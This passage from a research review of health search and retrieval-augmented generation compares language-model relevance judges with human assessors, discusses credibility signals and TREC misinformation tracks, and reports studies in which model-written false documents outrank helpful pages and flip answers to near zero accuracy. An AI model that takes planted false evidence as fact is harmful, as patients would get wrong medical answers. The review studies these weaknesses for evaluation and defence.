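They then compared the two league tables with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Tau ranges from −1, when one table reverses the order of the other, to 1, when both rank the systems in the same order. The result was 0.89, so the two sets of labels put only about 5% of pairs of systems in opposite order. Having people filter or correct UMBRELA's labels brought no clear improvement.

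Agreement was much weaker on single questions. When Upadhyay and colleagues calculated tau separately for each question and averaged the results, it fell to 0.55, which means that about 22% of pairs were ranked in the opposite order. Errors on one question partly cancel errors on another, so agreement is higher when scores are averaged over all 27 questions. Averaged scores are good enough for choosing a search engine, but they don't help a patient, who asks one question and gets an answer written from the pages the filter kept.

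UMBRELA was again more lenient than the assessors. Across the 27 questions, it graded an average of 110 passages per question as 2 or 3, while the assessors gave those grades to an average of 84. In another part of the study, it gave the top grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs for a question about disposing of electronic devices, though the assessor had rejected the passage. UMBRELA's grade sometimes seems to have been the right one. For a question about the Roman general Marius, it graded a passage that described him through clues, without naming him, as perfectly relevant, while the assessor gave the passage a 0. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second assessor for the same questions, so they could not say how much of the disagreement was normal variation between human assessors.

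Newer models still agree with people more closely on how whole systems rank than on individual questions. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, combined the grades of five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on longer questions. The combined labels ranked whole systems much as the human assessors did, with more scatter on individual questions. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier work in Brazilian Portuguese in which model labels reproduced the human ranking of systems on several measures, but not on precision and recall in the top ten results, which are the measures closest to what a filter does.

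### When a language model both ranks and judges

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, challenged the conclusion from TREC 2024 that language models can replace human assessors. That conclusion relied on Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of judgments rank the search systems being tested. They pointed out that poor systems are easy to tell from good ones, which raises tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51.

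Their main objection is that grading a passage and reranking it are the same task, so a developer can build the judge into the search system. One team at TREC 2024 did this on purpose, using GPT-4o's judgements to order its results. The team ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human assessors' labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA as its last reranking step. The results improved by human labels, which is good evidence that language models are useful rerankers. But UMBRELA's labels greatly exaggerated the improvement. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 when UMBRELA judged them and between 0.68 and 0.72 when people did. Among the top five, tau fell to −0.40, so the two rankings were closer to opposite than to identical. Only 27 questions were judged by hand, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap in scores is too large to dismiss.

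The problem can arise even when the judge and the reranker are different models. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) built artificial rankings from human assessors' labels. One was the best possible order of the passages that a keyword search had found, and the others contained deliberate mistakes. Several versions of Gemini then judged these rankings alongside those of real rerankers, most of which used Google's T5 models. On the 2019 questions, the best possible order scored 0.892 by human labels and the best reranker scored 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the scores were 0.864 and 0.947, so it rated the reranker above the order that was best by human labels.

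A preference for machine-written text doesn't seem to explain this. When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the new versions higher. Meng and colleagues found a more direct bias when they used rerankers as judges. Each reranker tended to give the best scores to its own rankings and to those of other models in its family.

This means a company cannot check the filter in its medical search product by having a similar model grade the pages the filter kept. The two models will tend to make the same mistakes, so the score will look excellent even if the filter is poor. The company needs relevance labels from people, ideally people who know medicine.

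### What physician trainees consider relevant

Few studies have compared models with medically trained people. In *Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a model that reads text and images graded the relevance of material for 35 medical topics and agreed with human judges at a kappa of 0.6. That is higher than in the general web tests, but the researchers tried various prompts to find the one that agreed best.

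In *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025), 36 physician trainees, most of them in the later years of training, answered multiple-choice questions about patient cases and labelled every sentence of each case as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. The researchers used labels only from trainees who had answered correctly, combined them by majority vote, and ended up with 1,300 questions. MedPAIR tests the text of patient cases, not web pages. Its irrelevant sentences are mostly true details about the patient, with no advertisements or false claims.

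The models' choices of important sentences matched the trainees' between 45% and 66% of the time. GPT-4o labelled the sentences itself and matched the trainees 48% of the time. For the three open models, the researchers instead used software that estimates which sentences most influenced the model's answer, so the figures are not strictly comparable. One case described a 29-year-old woman with low back pain whose new job involved walking several miles a day. The trainees rated the sentence about her job as having low relevance because it did little to settle the diagnosis, but Llama 70B's answer drew heavily on it.

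Hao and colleagues then removed everything except the highly relevant sentences and had the models answer again. The table shows the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly with the full case, with the sentences the trainees chose, and with the sentences GPT-4o chose.

| Question set | Full case | Trainees' choice | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU precision medicine | 95.6% | 96.4% | 97.4% |
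| JAMA Clinical Challenge | 68.5% | 78.7% | 78.9% |
| MedBullets | 74.5% | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| MedXpertQA | 16.4% | 41.2% | 25.2% |

Removing true but unhelpful details improved the answers, by about ten percentage points on two of the four sets. On three of the sets, the sentences GPT-4o selected worked as well as those the trainees selected, even though the two agreed on fewer than half the sentences, so disagreement with doctors does not always lead to worse answers. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, the trainees' selection worked much better than GPT-4o's. But sentences selected with the open models helped GPT-4o almost as much there, so medical judgement can't fully explain the difference.

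The labels also came only from trainees who had already found the right answer, so their selection partly reflects that answer, an advantage no live filter has. Even so, after the trainees' cuts, GPT-4o missed 2% to 7% of the questions it had answered correctly with the full case, depending on the set. The smaller Qwen-14B missed 9% to 19% of those it had answered correctly.

### When few passages are relevant

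A filter's mistakes matter more when most of the passages are irrelevant. Suppose a search returns 16 passages, of which 3.5 are relevant on average, the proportion in a study of medical questions described in a later section. The filter keeps 80% of the relevant passages and 25% of the irrelevant ones.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned by the search | 3.5 | 12.5 | 16 |
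| Kept | 2.8 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Dropped | 0.7 | 9.4 | 10.1 |

The filter makes the right decision on about 12.2 of the 16 passages, or 76%. Its kappa is 0.44, within the range that UMBRELA reached against NIST's assessors. But only 2.8 of the 5.9 passages it keeps for the answering model, or about 47%, are relevant to the question.

This happens because there are so many more irrelevant passages to make mistakes on. A quarter of 12.5 is more than four-fifths of 3.5. In general,

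precision = (k × s) ÷ (k × s + m × (1 − s))

where s is the share of returned passages that are relevant, k is the share of those that the filter keeps, and m is the share of irrelevant passages that it keeps by mistake. If half the passages were relevant, the same filter would have a precision of 76%. In the medical case collection, people had marked only 4.72% of 15,028 items as relevant, and there its precision would be about 14%.

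To raise precision to 80% in the example without losing more relevant passages, the filter could let through only about 6% of the irrelevant ones. The labels from Alaofi and colleagues suggest that this is hard. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 accepted roughly 35% of the passages that NIST had rejected. GPT-4o accepted about 15%, but it dropped a third of the relevant ones.

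## Can a relevance filter tell a reliable health page from a misleading one?

A relevance filter alone cannot tell a reliable health page from a misleading one, because a misleading page, like the wellness page about Dupixent, can answer the question directly. To catch one, developers have to add another signal, such as the website's reputation, the features of the page or a comparison with medical evidence. Researchers have tested all three, mostly on collections of old web pages and news articles.

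### Why a relevance score carries little information about truth

In *Towards Automated End-to-End Health Misinformation Free Search with a Large Language Model*, Pradeep and Lin (2024) point out that the collections usually used to train rerankers consist mainly of credible information. These collections contain few of the false passages that would teach a model to tell wrong answers from right ones, so a high score is weak evidence that a passage is true.

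However, relevance is somewhat related to trust. When Alwasiak and colleagues sorted search results for news articles with monoT5, the average trust rating of the top websites rose along with their relevance. Part of the rise in trust ratings may come from well-known publishers displacing small, unrated ones.

### The TREC Health Misinformation Tracks

TREC has run evaluations on this problem. In the 2020 Health Misinformation Track, which NIST's *Proceedings* (2020) summarise, teams searched news from January to April of that year for answers to 46 questions about COVID-19, such as "Can gargling salt water prevent COVID-19?" Under TREC's 2020 guidelines, assessors judged whether each article was useful for answering the question, whether it gave a yes or no answer, and how credible it was.

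In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and Smucker describe a broader test. They wrote 50 questions about treatments, such as "Should I apply ice to a burn?", half about treatments that help and half about ones that don't. They based each answer on a credible medical source. The teams searched more than a billion English web pages crawled in April 2019. Assessors had time to judge the results for only 35 questions, and the analysis covers 32 of them because the assessors found no harmful pages for the other three.

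The assessors gave each page up to three labels:

- Usefulness, from 0 to 2. A page got a 2 if it directly addressed whether the treatment works for the condition.
- Support, which recorded whether the page encouraged the treatment, discouraged it or did neither.
- Credibility, from 0 (low) to 2 (excellent).

TREC's *Assessing Guidelines* (2021) allowed assessors to label a page useful even if they thought it was false or dangerous, because searchers often don't recognise misinformation and so find it useful. The assessors did not judge correctness and were not told the right answers. Clarke and colleagues later worked out correctness from the support label, counting a page as correct if it encourages a treatment that helps or discourages one that doesn't, and incorrect if it does the opposite.

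They then combined the labels into one preference code:

| Code | Useful? | Correct? | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 | Yes | Correct | Excellent |
| 9 or 10 | Yes | Correct | Good |
| 7 or 8 | Yes | Correct | Low |
| 5 or 6 | Yes | Neutral | Excellent |
| 3 or 4 | Yes | Neutral | Good |
| 1 or 2 | Yes | Neutral | Low |
| 0 | No | | |
| −1 | Yes | Incorrect | Low |
| −2 | Yes | Incorrect | Good |
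| −3 | Yes | Incorrect | Excellent |

Where a row has two codes, the higher one is for very useful pages. The official Dupixent information would probably get a 12, the forum thread a 0 and the wellness page a −1. A page with the same false claim on a respected hospital's website would get a −3, because readers are more likely to believe it. A useless page ranks above every incorrect one, which is the reverse of how an ordinary relevance filter would order them.

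Clarke and colleagues scored each system by how closely its results matched two ideal rankings, one of helpful pages and one of harmful pages with the worst first. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a good system scores high for helpful pages and low for harmful ones.

| System (2021) | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| Keyword search plus a medical version of monoT5 | 0.195 | 0.153 |
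| Keyword search of a collection meant to contain only credible health pages | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| Separate models for usefulness, support and credibility | 0.137 | 0.095 |
| People searching for correct pages | 0.264 | 0.055 |
| Vera, with the right answer supplied | 0.297 | 0.038 |

Plain keyword search matched the harmful ranking more closely than the helpful one, as did 19 of the 41 entries that teams produced without human help or the organisers' answers. The medical reranker raised the helpful score considerably and the harmful score slightly. Pradeep and Lin found a stronger version of this pattern in the 2022 track, where monoT5 raised the helpful score from 0.193 to 0.284 and the harmful score from 0.149 to 0.194.

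### Vera and other early systems

The best system in the table, Vera, dates from before chatbots were common. Pradeep, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Vera*, reported that it came first in the 2020 track, 19.2 points ahead of the second-best entry, a relative improvement of 68%. It consists of a reranker and a second model that predicts whether a page answers the question with "true", "weak" or "false". The second model learned this from assessors' labels in the 2019 track. The final score is

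score = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × (t − f) if the right answer is yes

score = λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × (f − t) if the right answer is no

where t and f are the probabilities of "true" and "false", and λ sets how much relevance counts.

Suppose the wellness page has a relevance score of 0.95 and the official Dupixent page 0.90, so a reranker alone would put the wellness page first. Suppose t − f is 0.88 for the official page and −0.87 for the wellness page. With λ at 0.5, if the system correctly assumes that the answer is "yes", the official page scores 0.89 and the wellness page 0.04. If it wrongly assumes that the answer is "no", the official page scores 0.01 and the wellness page 0.91.

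Telling the pages apart therefore depends on knowing the right answer before the search. The organisers supplied it in 2020 and 2021 but withheld it in 2022, and Pradeep and Lin tried two ways to predict it. Averaging Vera's verdicts on the top 50 pages gave the right answer for 68% of the questions. When the right answer was "no", it still gave "yes" 48% of the time, so the number of pages recommending a treatment is a poor guide to whether it works. The second way was to ask a language model without showing it any pages. GPT-4 reasoned through each question before answering and was right 94% of the time, as often as a competing entry that relied on people.

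Vera scored 0.353 for helpful pages and 0.089 for harmful ones when it used GPT-4's answers, close to its scores with the true answers (0.360 and 0.080). But developers add search mainly to supply information that the model lacks, and in this system the information the model already has determines which pages rank highest. Today's models can answer more of these questions correctly than GPT-4 did, but their training data can't include a safety warning from last month. If a question depends on that warning, the system could demote the pages that carry it.

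A developer also has to decide how to combine the scores. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues, 2021) combined scores for relevance, credibility and misinformation. Its entries beat the median on every measure except harm, and averaging the scores tended to favour the helpfulness measure at the expense of the harm measure. An average lets a high relevance score offset a false claim. In the Dupixent example, raising λ to 0.95 leaves the wellness page at 0.86, just behind the official page at 0.90.

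### When a model writes the false page

In the TREC collections, people wrote nearly all the harmful pages. In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) tested harmful pages written by a language model. They took 49 questions from the 2020 and 2021 tracks, with up to ten helpful pages for each, and added the model's false documents. They then ranked the results with monoT5, a similar older reranker and two of OpenAI's embedding models. On average, a false document ranked above about 90% of the helpful pages for the same question. With monoT5 and the 2021 questions, the figure was 97%.

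GPT-4o classified 85% of these documents for the 2021 questions, and only 68% of those for 2020, as taking the intended false position. Bigdeli and colleagues also didn't test accurate documents written by the model that wrote the false ones, so the result can't show that rankers favour false text over accurate text. Rankers may instead favour fluent text that stays on the question. The effect on a patient is much the same, because a company can produce a fluent page for every question people ask about its product.

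Asking a model to spot the false documents did not help much either. GPT-4o missed 94% of them for the 2021 questions and 83% for the 2020 questions.

### Scoring relevance and accuracy together

Instead of relying on a model's memory for the right answer, a system can look it up in the medical literature first. Upadhyay and Viviani (2025), in *Enhancing Health Information Retrieval with RAG by Prioritizing Topical Relevance*, built such a system in three steps. The software searches PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and picks the ten sentences closest to the question. A language model then writes a 64-word answer from those sentences, with references. Finally, the software compares every web page with this short answer and calculates two scores:

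accuracy = 0.65 × agreement + 0.35 × similarity

final score = 0.45 × relevance + 0.55 × accuracy

Agreement is a model's estimate of how far the page supports the short answer, and similarity is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Upadhyay and Viviani chose the weights that worked best on five questions from each test collection, then left those questions out of the final test.

On the COVID-19 questions from TREC 2020, keyword search scored 0.205, the best earlier method 0.246, and the new method 0.272 with Llama 3 generating the text. The score averages how well the top ten results are ranked for relevance and for credibility. The gains were similar on a second collection of health questions.

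These results can't show that the method finds accurate pages, because Upadhyay and Viviani used only the labels for usefulness and credibility. TREC 2020 also labelled whether each article's answer was correct, but Upadhyay and Viviani left that label out and used credibility as a substitute for correctness.

In an example from the paper, the question was "can 5g antennas cause covid 19", and most of the ten sentences were about mobile networks or sensors. One came from a survey about reasons for refusing vaccination, which found no statistically significant difference in how people rated those reasons. Llama, GPT-3 or Falcon (the paper does not specify which) turned this into a statement that no statistically significant evidence links 5G to the pandemic, and cited the survey. The statement is true, but the survey does not support it, and the software would then have judged every web page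 against that statement.

The formula also penalizes misleading pages only lightly. A page that contradicts the short answer gets an agreement score of 0, the same as an unrelated page. The wellness page about Dupixent would get no agreement points but keep its points for relevance and similarity, so it would rank above the forum thread, although it should rank below it by TREC's preference codes.

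### Can a model rate credibility?

A filter can also assess whether the publisher is trustworthy. People judge this partly from general assumptions about a type of source, such as government agencies, and partly from what third parties report. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between conflicting sources, calls these presumed and reputed credibility.

NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check supply most of the third-party ratings that researchers use. At NewsGuard, trained journalists score news websites on nine criteria. As *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) explains, the scores run from 0 to 100, and anything below 60 counts as untrustworthy. Media Bias/Fact Check rates a source's factual reporting by its failed fact checks (40% of the rating), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%).

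Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared three models with these ratings. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B the text of 2,302 news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining the word. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly called a third of them unreliable. All three models misjudged reliable right-leaning sites more often than other reliable sites.

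On the 977 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models classified more than 90% of the high- and low-credibility sites correctly. They differed on the middle group, where GPT-4o mini rated 75% of sites unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half. Many health sites probably belong in this middle group, for example a clinic's blog that gives sound general advice and also promotes the clinic's own treatments.

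The models also listed keywords to explain their ratings, such as "neutral tone", "factual reporting" and "local news" for reliable sites. For unreliable sites, they listed "sensationalism", "bias" and "conspiracy", and picked out words from the homepages such as "natural cures", "big pharma" and "unverified claims". These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their ratings, but they suggest that tone has a strong influence. A page that calmly claims Dupixent does nothing for eczema has none of these warning signs. NewsGuard's journalists also check things a homepage may not show, such as whether the outlet corrects its mistakes.

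If a model has only a site's name, it needs to have come across the site in training to judge it. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) summarises an audit in which Yang and Menczer asked nine language models to rate websites from their names alone. The ratings correlated at about 0.50 with experts' ratings and 0.79 with one another, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. Larger models often declined to rate lesser-known sites, while smaller ones tended to guess and make more mistakes.

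Eldifrawi and colleagues tried rating sites from their articles instead. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 websites, about 7% of them on health and wellness, and hid the sites' names. Llama 3.3 checked each article against Google search results and sorted it as factual, mixed or misleading. Because a site's quality can change, they gave newer articles more weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (year of the newest article − year of this article + 1)

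A simple classifier then used the weighted shares to predict each site's factual rating on a five-point scale. It was right for 95% of the sites, compared with 90% when all articles counted equally. An earlier method that relied more on what a model had learned in training was right for 85%, and most of its errors were on the 30 sites that had appeared after the models' release.

This approach needs an average of 84 articles per site, so a company would have to rate sites in advance. The check against Google could also pass a false claim that many websites repeat.

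### Checklists for health websites

Doctors and librarians judged health websites long before language models existed, often with checklists. The Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) published the best-known short one in 1997. It has four criteria, and a page usually gets one point for each:

- Authorship: the page names its authors and gives their credentials and affiliations.
- Attribution: it lists references and sources.
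- Disclosure: it states who owns the site and who pays for it, including any advertising and conflicts of interest.
- Currency: it gives the dates on which the authors posted and updated it.

The HONcode, from the Health On the Net Foundation in Geneva, has eight principles. Several resemble the JAMA criteria, and others cover things such as protecting visitors' privacy and stating that the site does not replace a doctor. Websites applied to the foundation for review and could display a seal if they passed. The foundation stopped issuing the seal in 2022, so a seal still on a page does not show that the site meets the code now.

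Software can easily apply parts of these lists. A program can search a page for a date, and a language model can recognise an author's name or a list of references. Checking whether an author's credentials are real, or whether a site has left out a sponsor, requires information from outside the page. A passage-based filter may also miss the author, date and funding, because these are often at the top or bottom of a page and the passage it reads may come from the middle.

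TREC's assessors used many of the same cues, including the author's qualifications, references to medical studies and signs of advertising. Some teams in 2021 tried to automate such judgements. The team from Valencia compared each page's embedding with that of a reference document that met four credibility criteria, and combined the result with relevance scores. Its best combination scored 0.121 for helpful pages and 0.103 for harmful ones, barely different from the 0.117 and 0.104 of its plain keyword search. A team from Geneva trained a classifier on a credibility dataset from Microsoft and added a list of credible sites. Its best entry cut the harmful score by a third compared with the organisers' keyword search, but that entry also used a model that predicted whether pages support the treatment, so the reduction can't be attributed to credibility alone.

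A page can meet every item on a checklist and still be wrong. The owner of the wellness site could add a doctor's name, today's date, a funding statement and ten references, and the page would score four out of four on the JAMA criteria while still making its false claim. Incorrect pages that look credible are also common in the TREC collections. When Bigdeli and colleagues selected their test pages, at least 27 of the 35 questions from 2021 had an incorrect page whose credibility assessors had rated good or excellent. Accurate pages can also lose points, since the official information for a drug may not name an individual author. Researchers have also applied checklists to the pages that Google's AI Overviews cite, as a later section describes.

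For research papers, the type of study is a more specific cue. In medicine, studies are ranked by level of evidence, with reviews of randomised trials near the top and expert opinion near the bottom. In *Improving Biomedical Literature Search Engines for Medical Professionals*, Frihat (2024) trained classifiers to assign these levels to papers and used them in a search engine called WisPerMed. Frihat found that combining the levels with software that recognises genes, diseases and drugs made the results more precise and trustworthy. In a test with 131 medical practitioners, the search engine reduced search time and the number of queries, but the test measured the whole system, not the classifiers alone.

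The level of evidence describes only how researchers did a study, so a large trial can have a high level even after later trials have contradicted it. The classifier is also little use for most web pages, which don't report a study. A model could look up the studies that a page cites, but it would then have to check that the page reports them correctly.

### What each signal catches and misses

| Signal | Catches | Misses |
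|---|---|---|
| Reputation of the website | Known publishers of false health claims | False or outdated pages on respected sites; sites without a rating |
| Features of the page | Advertisements, anonymous pages, old pages with a date | False pages with an author, a date and references |
| Agreement with medical evidence | False claims, even on respected sites | Errors in the reference answer; questions on which the evidence is new or disputed |

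Reputation is the easiest signal to use because the software only has to look up a name, but the available lists leave out much of the web. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found Media Bias/Fact Check ratings for only 20.8% of ordinary search results and 18.7% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. The searches covered all subjects, and Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard, another rating service, both concentrate on news, so small hospitals and patient charities may be even less likely to have a rating. The ratings also apply to whole sites. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which used NewsGuard scores to study links in tweets, warns that the scores don't measure the accuracy of individual articles.

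Page features, such as references, work on unrated sites, but they are the easiest signal for a dishonest publisher to fake. A publisher can add references in a few minutes but needs years to build a good reputation.

Agreement with medical evidence is the only one of the three that checks the claim itself, and it would catch the false statement about Dupixent on any site. It also takes the most work, because the system needs a reliable answer before it can judge the pages. For common questions, a company could have doctors write the reference answers in advance. For rare diseases or new drugs, the answer would have to come from a model or a literature search, and a mistake in it would affect the judgment of every page.

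A developer who uses all three tests has to decide what to do when they disagree. Averaging the scores can let a misleading page through because it is relevant, and that page may then change the answer, as the next section describes. Requiring a page to pass every test guards better against false claims but would also drop correct pages from unrated sites. A system could instead reject only pages that contradict the evidence, and use reputation and page features to rank the rest. This would be fairly close to TREC's preference codes, which rank every incorrect page below useless ones, regardless of credibility.

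## What happens to the answer when a misleading page gets through?

When a model is given a misleading page along with a health question, it often answers incorrectly, even if it gets the question right without any page. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They left out the search and the filter and gave each model documents chosen in advance, so they knew which were right and which were wrong.

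### One question, one page

The questions came from the TREC health misinformation tracks, which include the correct answer to each question and labels for the pages. Amirshahi and colleagues kept the questions that had at least one helpful page and one misleading page, which they call "harmful". That left 22 questions about COVID-19 from 2020 and 27 about general treatments from 2021, with up to ten pages of each kind per question. They use the question "Can dupixent treat eczema?" to explain the design.

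They ran each question once without documents and then once with each document on its own. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the position each answer took, and an answer counted as right if its position matched TREC's. As a check, GPT-4o mini classified the same answers, and the two models agreed with a kappa of 0.90 for the 2020 questions and 0.82 for 2021. No person checked the labels, and the score covers only an answer's overall position, so an answer with the right position but a dangerous dose would count as right.

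The table shows the share of correct answers to the 2021 questions in neutral wording. The last column shows results for false documents that a language model wrote.

| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Model-written false document ("Liar") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
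| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

The choice of page mattered far more than the choice of model. Without documents, the models differed by up to 26 percentage points, but all were above 92% with a helpful page and below 44% with a harmful one.

The model-written documents came from the collection by Bigdeli and colleagues, which has six for every helpful page. How much damage they did depended on how the model had produced them:

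| Document | How the model produced it | Right answers from GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | Reworded an existing harmful page | 62.9% |
| Rewriter | Rewrote a harmful page in another style | 60.7% |
| Fact-Inversion | Reversed the claims in a helpful page | 34.5% |
| FSAP-InterQ | Imitated harmful pages about other questions | 20.5% |
| FSAP-IntraQ | Imitated harmful pages about the same question | 6.1% |
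| Liar | Wrote a new page from the question and the wrong answer | 4.4% |

Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that Liar documents are the most persuasive because the model could write them fluently, without keeping to the wording of an older page. Oddly, the reworded harmful pages did less damage than the originals, possibly because some of them no longer argued for the false claim. An earlier check had found that not all of these documents took the intended position.

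The models did better on the COVID-19 questions. GPT-5 answered 80.2% correctly with a harmful page and 31.1% with a Liar document. Amirshahi and colleagues think developers may have trained their models more heavily against pandemic misinformation than against other false claims, such as those about duct tape for warts. If so, the general questions better indicate what happens in an ordinary health search.

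### When is searching better than not searching?

Whether search helps depends on how often it supplies a harmful page. Suppose that a system retrieves one page per question, that the page is harmful for a share p of questions, and that it is helpful for the rest. If H is the model's accuracy with a helpful page and M its accuracy with a misleading one, then

accuracy with search = (1 − p) × H + p × M

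Search breaks even when this equals B, the accuracy without any document. Solving for p gives

p = (H − B) ÷ (H − M)

For the 2021 questions in neutral wording:

- GPT-5: (98.7 − 81.6) ÷ (98.7 − 43.4) = 17.1 ÷ 55.3 ≈ 0.31
- GPT-4.1: (98.2 − 88.9) ÷ (98.2 − 37.7) = 9.3 ÷ 60.5 ≈ 0.15

GPT-5 therefore does better with search only if fewer than about 31% of the pages are harmful, and GPT-4.1 only if fewer than about 15% are. GPT-4.1 has the lower limit mainly because it did better without documents and so had less to gain from them. The same calculation gives a limit of 22% for Llama 3 8B and about 50% for the DeepSeek model, which did worst without documents. If the harmful pages are Liar documents, the limits fall to about 18% for GPT-5 and 10% for GPT-4.1.

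These limits are very rough because B comes from only 27 questions. GPT-4.1 got 24 right and GPT-5 got 22, so a difference of two questions produces most of the gap between 15% and 31%. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy without documents runs from 66.7% to 96.3%. Putting those two values into the formula gives break-even points of 58% and 4%. For GPT-4.1, the interval reaches 100%, and at that accuracy search could never help.

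The formula also leaves out pages that don't answer the question, and it assumes that harmful pages turn up equally often for easy and hard questions.

### How often the page is wrong in practice

Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, compared search engines, language models, and language models given search results. They sent 150 yes-or-no questions from the 2020, 2021 and 2022 TREC tracks to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected the top 20 results. monoT5 picked out a relevant passage from each page, and GPT-3 classified the passage as answering "yes", "no" or neither.

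Between 50% and 70% of the results gave the right answer, with no significant difference between the search engines. Most of the others gave no answer. Of the results that did answer, 80% to 90% were right. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues put the share of wrong answers at 10% to 15%, well under GPT-5's break-even point but close to GPT-4.1's. An automatic reader produced these figures, so they also include its mistakes.

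They also simulated two kinds of user. A "lazy" user accepted the first answer in the results, while a "diligent" one read on until it had three answers and followed the majority. The diligent user did not make fewer wrong decisions. Comparing a few pages from the same list is therefore a weak check for people, and probably for models.

The seven models were four from OpenAI (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4), Google's Flan-T5, Meta's Llama 3, and MedLlama3, a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training. Without search, they answered about 80% of the questions correctly, though the figure varied with the prompt. Some mistakes contradicted medical consensus. For example, GPT-4 said some research suggests that evening primrose oil may help eczema, which the evidence does not support.

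All the models got the same few questions wrong, and the search engines did badly on those questions too. Across all questions, 50% to 60% of the top ten results gave the right answer, compared with 4% to 23% for these hard ones. The break-even formula therefore overstates the benefit of search, because search tends to supply good pages for questions that the model would have answered correctly anyway.

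Fernández-Pichel and colleagues then gave five of the models passages from Google's top results. On the COVID-19 questions, four of the five did worse with the passages. On the other two sets, the models tended to improve, and the weakest gained most. With one prompt, text-davinci-002 rose from 36% to more than 70% on the 2021 questions. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, since each set had only 50 questions. Given three passages at once, the models hardly ever failed if all three were correct, but their accuracy dropped sharply if all three were wrong.

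### Good and bad pages together

Real systems give the model several pages, so Amirshahi and colleagues also tested mixtures of pages, using only GPT-4.1. They first paired a helpful page with a harmful or model-written one, in both orders. On questions whose wording agreed with the evidence, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time when it had only a Liar document, 39.1% when a helpful page came before the Liar document, and 45.0% when the helpful page came after it. They conclude that helpful evidence protects the answer and that its position matters little.

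The protection looks weaker compared with the test without documents, in which GPT-4.1 got 92.5% of the same questions right. A search that returned one good page and one Liar document would therefore have cut its accuracy by about half.

The next test was closer to a real pipeline. The researchers cut all the documents into overlapping passages of 512 words, ranked them with monoT5 and gave GPT-4.1 the top ten. About 78% of the documents were model-written, but they supplied 92% to 94% of the top passages. Helpful pages made up 13% of the documents but supplied only 5% of the top passages. For neutral questions, GPT-4.1 was right 24.9% of the time on the 2020 set and 13.0% on the 2021 set. This is close to a worst case, because an ordinary search would rarely return so many false pages, but it also shows that a standard reranker can select a worse mix of passages than the collection contains.

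Finally, they built pools with a fixed majority, either eight helpful passages followed by two bad ones or eight bad passages followed by two helpful ones. With a helpful majority, GPT-4.1 often got every neutral question right. With eight Liar passages, it got 4.35% of the 2021 questions right even when the wording favoured the right answer. On the COVID-19 questions, it was right 93.76% of the time when the eight bad passages were rewritten harmful pages and 24.95% when they were Liar documents. The majority always came first, so the test can't separate the effect of numbers from the effect of position. The percentages also look like fractions of 23 and 16, which suggests that these pools covered even fewer questions than the other tests.

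In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with more pages, using 920 pairs of web pages that gave opposite answers to 81 TREC questions. The models had to answer yes or no. The table shows the share of right answers from two OpenAI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Meditron3-8B, which is Llama 3.1 8B with medical training.

| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
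|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
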